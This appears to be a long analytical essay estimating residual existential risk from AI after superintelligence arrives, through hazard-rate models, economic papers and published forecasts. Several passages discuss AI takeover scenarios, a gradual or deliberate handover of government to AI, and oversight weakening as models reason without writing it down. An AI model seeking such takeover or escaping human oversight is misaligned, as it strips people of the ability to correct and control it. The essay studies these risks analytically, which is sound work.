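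Aligned systems might also warn people about what was happening. Warnings would help most if the problem were ignorance. But a company that knows delegation is bad for humanity may still delegate if its competitors do, so people would also need agreements. It would also help if people owned the machines and lived on the income. Retired people already live without working, but they can vote, and they depend on institutions run by people who expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows how well people's claims to income would hold up if those institutions no longer needed any humans.

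### Rival systems and new weapons

Even if every AI system is aligned with its owner, the owners may want incompatible things. Two governments with obedient superintelligences could still fight a war, and each would have a reason to give its system more freedom if waiting for human approval slowed it down. *AI Survival Stories* adds that AI systems don't need to be superintelligent to be dangerous. Millions of human-level AIs in charge of much of the economy and its weapons could end up in a strategic conflict with people.

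The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using competition for defence. As Mowshowitz describes the idea, aligned AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. This could keep residual risk low for a long time if the lead lasts. Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the current path, and Mowshowitz points out that the plan needs a limit on the speed of progress that nobody knows how to set or enforce.

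New technology could upset that balance. In his lecture, Ball described a rush to fix software flaws found by AI so that criminals couldn't exploit them, and he expected each new capability with both good and bad uses to start a similar race. After superintelligence, discoveries that would have taken a century might arrive within a few years. Christiano's 9% estimate for extinction from causes other than takeover includes such dangers. He wouldn't describe these deaths as "from AI", but they would happen soon after powerful AI arrived.

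One commenter on those estimates was more sceptical, arguing that the world is robust and would take active effort to derail. Superintelligence could also speed up defences, such as vaccines and secure software. If attack and defence both speed up, most of the danger may come in the years just after superintelligence arrives, when new weapons appear faster than institutions can adapt. A forecaster who expects this should assign a high residual risk to the first decade after arrival and a much lower one to later decades, rather than a constant rate.

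### The handover debate

In November and December 2026, AI researchers and executives argued publicly about whether people should deliberately give power to aligned superintelligence. Ball had helped prompt the debate in October by attacking what he called the "silent consensus", the belief that AI will inevitably replace humans as the main force in society. He said people in the industry accepted this outcome because they thought it was inevitable, not because they thought it was good.

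Teslo heard a similar view from someone at a large AI company, who didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI but saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and feared extinction more. Teslo also quotes an essay in which Scott Alexander makes a more positive case for handover. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo asks how anybody could establish that the AI was benevolent, and where most of humanity would get to consent.

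*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought people should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer. The comparison is good for tasks where everyone agrees what success looks like, such as avoiding crashes. But people disagree about what a government should be trying to achieve, so nobody could tell from a safety record whether an AI governs well.

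Amodei rejected the report's account of his views the same day, saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He argued that it would be wrong to give up self-determination even if autocracy made better decisions, which he doubts, and he thinks the same argument applies to government by AI. He distinguished this from letting AI drive a car or design a drug, which he often supports.

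Not everyone believed Amodei's denial that he supports AI handover. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) says that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Teslo had been in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay, so her estimate is probably a rough impression. Mowshowitz, however, found that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements.

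The residual risk depends less on Amodei's private opinion than on whether his distinction between tasks and government can survive. If AI systems write the budget, run the courts' paperwork and plan the country's defence, each job is a task, but officials who no longer understand the work can't easily overrule the systems. Many small delegations could then add up to a handover that nobody chose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also opposes a gradual handover. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he said preventing one means dealing with competitive pressure and with accidental and intentional transfers of control.

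Because of this pressure, the executives' opposition is weak evidence that handover won't happen. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" replied to the critics that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that the most successful organisations for decades have been those that gave more of themselves to machines. Suppose twenty governments each have an independent 5% chance per decade of handing power to an AI. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If each handover had a one-in-twenty chance of leading to an existential catastrophe, the risk would be about 5% per decade, ten times the residual risk in the worked example. These numbers are invented, but they show how a policy that nearly every government rejects could still contribute most of the risk.

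Handover could also reduce risk. If the system is aligned and governs well, it can prevent wars and reckless AI projects that people would have allowed. As with lock-in, people would be trading many smaller risks for a single large one. Those who want to keep control have yet to explain how they would do it. Mowshowitz opposes handover, but thinks that once superintelligence exists, every known alternative looks even worse. He concludes that people shouldn't build it until someone has a better plan. Following that advice would remove residual risk for as long as the restraint lasted, but would leave the risk from superintelligence built later.

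### What has to hold for ever

*AI Survival Stories* describes four ways humanity might survive powerful AI over the next few thousand years. Only some of them can succeed once and for all.

| Survival story | What protects humanity | How long it must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Science never produces sufficiently powerful AI | For ever, but a law of nature would need no upkeep |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | As long as anyone could break the ban |
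| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that prevent them from destroying humanity | Perhaps only once, if aligned systems can align successors and stop misaligned rivals |
| Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous systems | As long as dangerous systems could appear |

A technical plateau is permanent only if the barrier can't be overcome. A shortage of training data might delay powerful AI for decades, but probably not for thousands of years. A ban would require every country and company to keep resisting the benefits of breaking it. The paper considers bans on AGI, on all machine learning and even on programming languages. Researchers could gradually cross the unclear boundary of a narrow ban, but a broad ban would require people to give up far more. The paper's suggestions for enforcement include treaties, controls on specialised chips and a taboo like the one against human cloning.

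If either plateau ends in 2080, the resulting danger comes from superintelligence arriving late and isn't residual risk. If people use the time during a ban to solve alignment, the ban has to last only until they succeed, rather than for thousands of years, although they would need some way of knowing that they had succeeded.

Once superintelligence exists, avoiding catastrophe depends on alignment and oversight. Oversight must continue indefinitely, and the paper argues that safety measures must become arbitrarily reliable as systems become arbitrarily powerful. Oversight tools may also become less effective. According to Business Today, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

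Alignment could be permanent, but only under the conditions in the table. If aligned systems can't stop other people from building misaligned ones, every new project repeats the original risk. The paper's definition of survival includes cases where AI holds political control but leaves people considerable freedom in their personal lives. If a forecaster regards a permanent loss of political control as an existential catastrophe, alignment has to protect more than the paper requires, and gradual disempowerment makes up more of the remaining risk.

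A forecaster can estimate the remaining risk by judging how likely a surviving world is to be relying on each of these routes. Suppose there is a 75% chance that it has achieved lasting alignment, with almost no further risk, and a 25% chance that it depends on oversight that has a 2% chance of failing each decade. The risk in the first decade is then about 0.25 × 2%, or 0.5%. If the 75% and 25% were swapped, it would be about 1.5%.

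## How fast residual risk must fall

A residual risk of 0.1% per decade, a fifth of the figure in the worked example, adds up to about 1% over a century. But if it stayed constant, the chance of catastrophe would be 9.5% within a thousand years, 63% within ten thousand and more than 99.99% within a hundred thousand. Humanity would last about 10,000 years on average.

The chance of surviving forever is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard over all future time. This chance is above zero only if H is finite. Any constant hazard above zero adds up to infinity over time, so the hazard must keep falling fast enough for H to stay finite.

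### Three paths for the hazard

The table shows the chance of catastrophe on three paths, each with a cumulative hazard of 0.01 in the first century. On the first path, every later century is as dangerous as the first. On the second, the hazard falls as 1/t, so the second century has half the hazard of the first and the hundredth has a hundredth. On the third, the hazard halves every century.

| Time from now | Constant | Falls as 1/t | Halves each century |
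|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 years | 9.5% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 years | 63% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| 1 million years | About 100% | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| 1 billion years | About 100% | 15% | 2.0% |
| For ever | 100% | 100% | 2.0% |

If the hazard starts at 1% per century and halves each century, the total hazard is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.02, which leaves a 98% chance of surviving forever. If it instead falls as 1/t, with t in centuries, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of catastrophe takes about 10³² years to reach 50%, and the universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old.

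A falling hazard is safe only if it starts low. If the hazard were 0.2 in the first century, the chance of catastrophe within 10,000 years would be 65% if the hazard fell as 1/t and 33% if it halved every century.

The hazard doesn't have to fall exponentially for lasting survival to be possible. If it falls as 1/t², the total hazard over all time is finite and the chance of catastrophe is 1.6%. But a decline that is too slow, or that stops above zero, rules out lasting survival.

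### What might follow an AI takeover

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model the hazard of human extinction after an AI takeover. A takeover can go well if the AI's goals are aligned with human flourishing and the AI is "corrigible", which here means it can correct its goals as it learns more without corrupting them.

| After takeover | Extinction hazard | Long-run survival |
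|---|---|---|
| The AI is aligned and corrigible | Zero | Certain |
| The AI doesn't care about people | Immediate extinction | None |
| Its goals leave out something people need, such as oxygen | Extinction at once, or when new technology lets the AI do without it | None |
| Its goals include something lethal, such as a new addictive drug | Extinction at once or at a later date | None |
| It ignores dangerous side effects of economic growth | Rises with consumption | None |
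| It stops working after people have come to depend on it | Depends on whether people can rebuild | Uncertain |

Survival is certain in the first case only because the model leaves out risks unrelated to AI. Growiec and Prettner note that a small constant hazard from other causes would make extinction certain again.

In the case with side effects, the hazard rises over time instead of falling. In one version, it is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at subsistence level and grows at a rate g, the hazard after t years is εgt, where ε measures how dangerous growth is. The average time to extinction is then √(π/(2εg)). Suppose growth is 30% a year and ε is 0.001, a value invented for illustration. The chance of extinction is 1.5% in the first decade and 78% within a century.

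Growiec and Prettner don't estimate how likely each case is, but they show how the risk might divide. In their example, there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives, and the same chance that it then takes over, that it is misaligned, and that it is not corrigible if it is aligned. The probability of doom is then 18.75%, of which 12.5 points come from AI that is misaligned from the start and 6.25 points, a third of the total, are residual risk from AI that goes wrong later.

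They then ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for 30% growth. Their main case uses a discount rate of 3% a year and a fairly high aversion to risk:

- If the only danger is immediate extinction, the planner accepts a risk of up to 0.28%.
- If extinction is certain, it must come at least 196 years after takeover.
- If there is a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction, the planner accepts up to a 1.2% chance that the AI is not corrigible and causes extinction after 50 years.
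- If the hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts.

The first two limits are equivalent. At a 3% discount rate, welfare 196 years from now counts for 0.28% as much as welfare today, so losing everything after that date is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. At a 0.2% discount rate, the earliest acceptable date for extinction is more than 3,500 years away.

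The limits also depend on how much people gain from extra consumption. In the main case, the benefit approaches a ceiling, so faster growth justifies little extinction risk. If the benefit instead grows with the logarithm of consumption, which has no ceiling, the planner accepts a 45% risk of immediate extinction. But this planner would still give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk, if the fast growth came anyway. The case for spending on safety therefore depends much less on how people value extra consumption than the 0.28% limit does.

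### Growing rich enough to pay for safety

One reason to expect the hazard to fall is that richer societies can afford more safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a society in which new technology raises both possible consumption and the hazard. People can lower the hazard by giving up some consumption, such as by banning dangerous processes or paying for pandemic detection. While they are poor, they value consumption too much to give up much of it. As they grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, which the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution.

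In the model, the hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people actually take, and δ̄ is a constant. Several assumptions must hold for a positive chance of surviving for ever:

- Technology keeps growing. It can grow more slowly than exponentially, but not too slowly.
- β is greater than α, so people could lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety.
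- The benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough. The number γ measures how quickly, and it must be greater than 1.
- Society balances consumption against safety optimally, though it may care little about the distant future.

The hazard's path depends on γ. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. If γ is exactly 1, it falls as 1/t. If γ is above 1, it falls exponentially in the long run. Estimates from economics mostly support a γ above 1.

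In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, peaks about 25 years from now and eventually falls by 0.4% a year, which halves it roughly every 170 years. The chance of surviving forever is about 65%. Assuming a steady 0.4% annual decline after the peak, the chance of catastrophe in the next hundred years is roughly 13%, so most of the 35% total risk comes later. These figures are not a forecast, because they chose the inputs partly to make the curve easy to see.

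Faster growth also lowers risk in the model, because a society that advances faster spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of lasting survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. Stopping growth would leave humanity permanently with whatever dangerous technology it already had.

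This argument works best for state risk. For a step risk, such as the arrival of superintelligence, going faster may only make the same danger come sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed is ambiguous in this case, and that stopping would be safest.

Technology can also grow too fast for safety measures to keep up if the two aren't linked. To adapt one of their examples, suppose safety measures cut the hazard by a factor of (1 + t)², however fast technology advances. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard falls as 1/(1 + t)^1.5 and its total over time is finite. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard falls only as 1/(1 + t)^0.5 and catastrophe is certain.

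The model's assumption that policy is optimal is the hardest one to accept for AI. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of an early version of the model, argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Laboratories racing to build superintelligence have a similar problem, and greater wealth could simply pay for a faster race.

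### How far the risk must drop

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) questions the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon become very low. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase for the period when a civilisation can destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control its technology. Thorstad argues that people who think risk is high need this hypothesis if they also think reducing the risk is astronomically valuable.

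If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect four more centuries on average. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one more, because later centuries would be as dangerous as before. The gain is much larger if the danger ends. The table shows the average number of centuries gained by cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
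|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

With two perilous centuries, the cut raises the chance of surviving both from 64% to 65.6%. If the later risk is 0.01% per century, the safe period lasts about 10,000 centuries on average, so the extra 1.6 percentage points add an expected 160 centuries. For a gain this large, the risk has to fall 2,000-fold within two centuries and stay that low for around a million years. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the chance of reaching safety is only about 1%.

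Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a drop too weak. One is that humanity will become wiser and more united. He replies that a country with 5% of the world's people already has 5% of the world's interest in survival, so safety would matter at most 20 times as much to a world government. That is far short of the 2,000-fold drop in risk required, although a government that cared 20 times as much about safety could cut the risk by a factor of more than 20.

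He also criticised Aschenbrenner's original growth model, in which consumption drives the hazard, arguing that the largest risks come from technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. The 2024 model largely meets this objection by making technology the source of danger. It doesn't meet his other objection, that governments underinvest in safety because every country benefits from what the others spend.

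Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage the risks. His paper therefore doesn't refute the case for a low residual risk after superintelligence, but it shows how much an aligned superintelligence would have to achieve.

Readers replied to him on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post also titled *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. One found it implausible that the later risk would stay constant, since a larger civilisation with more resources should be harder to destroy. This reader also pointed out that engineers routinely make failures thousands of times less likely. But engineers usually test a design many times and learn from its failures, which nobody can do with human extinction. Another reader suggested that the risk might never fall to zero because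 expanding aliens could one day displace humanity.

Another reply was that a time of perils is no stranger than the alternatives. Humanity's long history shows that the risk used to be low. If it is high now, it must either stay high or fall, and neither is obviously more natural. A critic answered that Thorstad doubts something narrower, a short period of danger followed by very low risk, and that a risk which oscillates or drifts at random would usually not follow that pattern. The first commenter admitted overlooking oscillation, but still thought that general considerations couldn't justify odds of 100,000 to 1 against a time of perils. That seems right, but such considerations can't justify much confidence in a time of perils either, so a forecaster needs a specific reason to expect the risk to fall.

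Thorstad argued that, in most models, survival requires risk to keep falling at least exponentially. A slower decline can be enough, as on the 1/t² path, but it must still continue indefinitely.

### A forecast that stops after a century

The worked example assumes a residual risk of 0.5% per decade from 2057. It gives a 23.7% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2126 and a 66% chance that superintelligence has arrived by then and humanity is safe so far. If the residual risk stays at 0.5% per decade after 2126, that 66% falls to 0.4% over the next 10,000 years. If the risk instead halves every century after 2126, the figure never falls below about 60%.

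Residual risk can therefore add little to this century's total and still largely determine how long humanity survives afterward. Cutting it from 0.5% to 0.05% per decade would lower the total to 2126 by only about two percentage points, but would lengthen humanity's average future after a safe transition from about 2,000 years to 20,000. Removing all 21.5 points of risk from the arrival of superintelligence would make reaching that future almost a third more likely, but would not lengthen it. Someone who cares mainly about people alive this century, or who discounts the future at 3% a year, should still give priority to reducing the risk from its arrival.

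A forecaster may also be unsure which path the hazard will take. If a constant hazard of 1% per century and one that starts at 1% and halves each century are equally likely, the probability of surviving forever is half of 98%, or 49%. A century without catastrophe would barely change that estimate, because such a century is about 99% likely on either path.

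## What published forecasts imply for each decade

Most published forecasts of catastrophe from AI give one probability for one date, so they can't be used to divide the risk among decades. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, has twice collected forecasts for three dates. Its 2022 tournament included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. In May and June 2026 it asked a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public similar questions.

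The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers. It counts as a catastrophe any five-year period in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive at its start. The experts answered under two assumptions about AI in 2030: slow progress, where it is only a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

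The table compares the experts' median answers with those from the 2022 tournament, which Hadshar and the institute summarised, and with five forecasts that each have a single date. Samotsvety is a small team of experienced forecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, compared sceptics with worried experts. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, and its result appears in Sizzltek Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia. The safety leaders are the 59 people whose AGI dates appeared earlier.

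| Date | Group | Outcome | Condition | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people | None | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 2022 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people | None | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI leaves under 5,000 people alive | None | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts | AI leaves under 5,000 people alive | None | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
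| 2022 | Samotsvety | Existential catastrophe through AI takeover | None | – | – | 25% |
| 2023 | Sceptics | Extinction or permanent collapse from AI | None | – | – | 0.12% |
| 2023 | Worried experts | Extinction or permanent collapse from AI | None | – | – | 20% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | – | – | 5% (within 100 years) |
| February 2026 | Safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | None | – | – | 25% |
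| May–June 2026 | Expert panel | AI kills over 10% of people | Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| May–June 2026 | Expert panel | AI kills over 10% of people | Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

### Points per decade

If progress is rapid, the panel's cumulative median rises by 4 percentage points over the two decades from 2031 to 2050, an average of 2 points per decade, and by 5 points over the following five decades, an average of 1 point.

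| Forecast | Up to 2030 | Per decade, 2031–2050 | Per decade, 2051–2100 | Share after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 experts, rapid progress | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2026 experts, slow progress | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 2022 AI experts, 10% die | 0.35 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 2022 superforecasters, 10% die | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 66% |
| 2022 AI experts, extinction | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 63% |
| 2022 superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.07 | 92% |

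The 1 point before 2031 in the top row covers only about four and a half years, so the yearly risk stays roughly level until 2050 and then halves. This pattern is strange if the danger comes mainly from the arrival of superintelligence. In the rapid scenario, AI can already do everything at least as well as the best humans by 2030, yet half the century's risk comes after 2050. Some of that later risk could be due to delay, or to superintelligence arriving long after AI that only equals the best humans. The rest is residual risk. If all the risk after 2050 were residual, the rate would be about twice the 0.5% per decade in the worked example, though for a milder outcome, since humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people.

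With slow progress, the risk is tiny before 2031 and then rises, which makes sense because the scenario describes AI only up to 2030 and leaves room for superintelligence in the 2040s. A critic of an earlier survey of the panel objected that the survey's slowest scenario already described something close to AGI. The slow column should therefore be read as a forecast for a world where superintelligence arrives later, not one where it never arrives.

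An unconditional forecast depends on how likely rapid progress is. If the two scenarios were equally likely, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.5% by 2030, 3% by 2050 and 6% by 2100. That is about 1.2 percentage points per decade until 2050 and 0.6 afterwards.

The experts also expected smaller disasters, and expected them sooner. They gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, they thought it had an even chance of coming by 2035. About 31 percentage points of the 62% therefore fall in the first nine and a half years, and about 31 in the next fifteen. Some panellists thought such events would lead governments to impose protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while others doubted it. Both groups agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less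 time to adapt.

None of these forecasts dates a catastrophe by when it becomes unavoidable. If people permanently lost control of AI in 2029 and the deaths began in 2033, the panel's definition would put the catastrophe in the 2030s.

### Why the subtraction is only approximate

Medians don't always add up across decades, so subtracting them can mislead too. Suppose three forecasters give these cumulative probabilities:

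| | By 2050 | By 2100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 10% | 10 points |
| Second | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| Third | 8% | 20% | 12 points |
| Median | 5% | 10% | 10 points |

Subtracting the medians gives 5 percentage points for 2051–2100, or 1 per decade, but the median forecaster expects 10. The invented medians in the bottom row are the same as the panel's, so the panel's true figure for each of those decades could be well above or below 1 point.

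Rounding adds to the uncertainty, because people asked for a small probability tend to answer 1%, 5% or 10%. If the panel's 5% by 2050 had been 4%, the risk would be nearly steady, at 1.5 percentage points per decade before 2050 and 1.2 after. If it had been 6%, the risk would fall by about two thirds, from 2.5 points per decade to 0.8.

Some answers may be inconsistent. A participant in the 2022 tournament recalled that some people gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which would imply a negative probability for the years in between. The participant hoped the organisers had removed those answers.

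### The tournament of 2022

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Participants debated in teams and could win prizes for good arguments, but the AI experts and superforecasters barely moved towards each other. The AI experts' median probability of extinction was eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030.

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though that fifth included only five AI experts. Superforecasters predicted other participants' answers better mainly because they predicted one another well, which may only mean that they knew one another.

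After the tournament, some participants answered again, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. If all the risk came from AGI that arrives by 2070, dividing each group's first median by its second would imply a 23% chance of AGI by that date for the superforecasters and 33% for the experts.

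However, the follow-up question was about human extinction and didn't mention AI as the cause. Hadshar treats the answers as forecasts of extinction from AI, and participants may have meant them that way. But the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was also 1%, and *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives 6% for experts across all the tournament's fields. The assumption about AGI may therefore have raised people's estimates much less than it appears to have.

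The same follow-up also covers the 22nd century. If AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk rises from 1% by 2100 to 3% by 2200, so they put twice as much risk in the 22nd century as in all the years before it. The experts' median rises only from 6% to 7%. The superforecasters apparently expected AGI to remain dangerous for a long time, or to become dangerous only after a long delay.

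### Sceptics and the next thousand years

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts worried about AI. Over eight weeks they read, argued and made forecasts. The worried group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction through AI, a halving of the population, and a fall in average human wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

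| Period | Worried experts | Sceptics | Worried, per decade | Sceptics, per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.5 points | 1.0 points |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% | 0.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.01 points | 0.24 points |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% | | |

The two groups nearly agreed on the total risk over the millennium but disagreed about its timing. The worried experts placed almost all of the risk before 2100, which is consistent with expecting one dangerous transition followed by safety. The sceptics expected slightly more risk per decade in the 22nd century than in this one.

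The sceptics' column also shows that the sum of medians for separate periods can be far from the median for the whole span. Their medians for the three periods add up to 39.6%, almost ten points more than their median for the whole millennium.

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried experts. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried experts' median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics argued that important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. They gave this last possibility a 20% chance, while the worried experts gave it 4%.

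One sceptic thought AI would need a long time to become superintelligent, more time to become misaligned, and another long time to kill everyone. This person would have viewed the danger substantially differently for the 22nd to 24th centuries. Someone who holds the rest of this view, but has become more confident since 2023 that superintelligence will come soon, would have to move much of the risk into this century.

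Humanity could recover from a halved population or a miserable century, so the 40% and 30% are not forecasts of existential catastrophe. The original question was too narrow, because it counted only extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion for a million years. One reader objected that a typical AI takeover wouldn't count, since the economy would grow enormously and the AIs would keep some people alive. When the researchers asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humans within five years, before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%.

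### Forecasts with a single date

To divide a forecast with a single end date by decade, we also need probabilities for when AGI will arrive. The safety leaders' median estimate was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. If AGI is certain to arrive by 2100, is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, and would cause any catastrophe soon afterward, then the typical respondent's AGI dates put about 6 of the 25 percentage points before 2030, 6 in the three years after that and 12.5 later.

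That is only a rough guide, because the question covered every cause of extinction and respondents understood disempowerment differently. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another counted a future as disempowered only if it kept few or none of our values. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 were 70% or more, which pulled the average up to 34%.

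Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived by 2070, and a 32% chance that AGI would arrive within 20 years. If catastrophe follows AGI quickly, multiplying these gives about a 12% chance of catastrophe before 2042, or 6 percentage points per decade. Samotsvety attributed about four fifths of AI risk to takeover, so its 25% for takeover implies a total risk of about 31% by 2100. The remaining 19 points average 3.3 per decade. As with the safety leaders, the risk per decade is higher early on because AGI is more likely to arrive then.

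The AI Impacts survey is harder to convert into estimates for each decade. The median researcher gave a 5% chance of catastrophe within 100 years and the average was 14.4%, so a minority must have given much higher answers. The researchers' median dates for full automation were also spread over many decades, so there is no good way to choose a single distribution of arrival dates for dividing the 5% among decades.

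### The ten-year warnings of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His remark gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). Hubinger regards today's chatbots as a low extinction risk and is worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

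International Business Times reports that the same week, the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton about the risk that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years, and he said that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Calling 10% reasonable is a weaker claim than forecasting 10%, since someone could also find 3% or 30% reasonable. He had earlier put the probability of extinction at 10% to 20%, without giving a date. If he stands by both estimates, he places at least half of the total risk within the next ten years.

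At a conference in October, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, gave a one in three chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years without anyone telling it to, according to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. He said that the outcome "depends on what we do next". NDTV's Hindi report, *चैटबॉट नहीं, ये AI हैं इंसानों के लिए खतरा* (2026), says the estimate covers either extinction or the complete ruin of civilisation, and describes it as a practical judgement with no formal calculation behind it. The Hindi headline misreports the one in three chance as the death of 33% of the population.

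Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was the most pessimistic. Asked whether humans might not be around in ten years, he answered "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point", according to Business Today. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes MIT professor Max Tegmark as putting the chance of losing control in the next few decades "way above 50%" if companies race without any limits. Tegmark's forecast could be much less pessimistic than Soares's, because it covers a broader outcome over a longer period and assumes such a race.

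Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 that "AI takeover in the next ten years is like 35%". His colleague Greenblatt had put the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25%, and Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with that analysis. Together these give about a 9% chance of extinction, which is close to Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent", so Shlegeris and Hubinger may have nearly the same expectations. One difference is that Greenblatt's 25% allows 300 years for extinction, although he expects most of the deaths within a few years of takeover.

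Paul Christiano's September estimate of a 15% chance of takeover within three years also fits with Shlegeris's, since a constant hazard that reaches 35% in ten years gives 12% in the first three. Like Shlegeris, Christiano separates takeover from death. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as writing that if humanity permanently loses control of superintelligence, "then most people could die".

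A ten-year forecast from September 2026 covers a little over three years of the 2020s and almost seven of the 2030s. If the hazard were constant, a 10% risk would divide into 3.4 percentage points before 2030 and 6.6 after. But Hubinger is worried about a particular event, so his split would depend on when he expects it. None of these statements includes that timing.

All of these estimates are far higher than the 2026 panel's. Even if AI progress is rapid, the panel's medians imply only about a 2% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by September 2036. Hubinger gives at least five times that probability to AI killing everyone, without assuming rapid progress.

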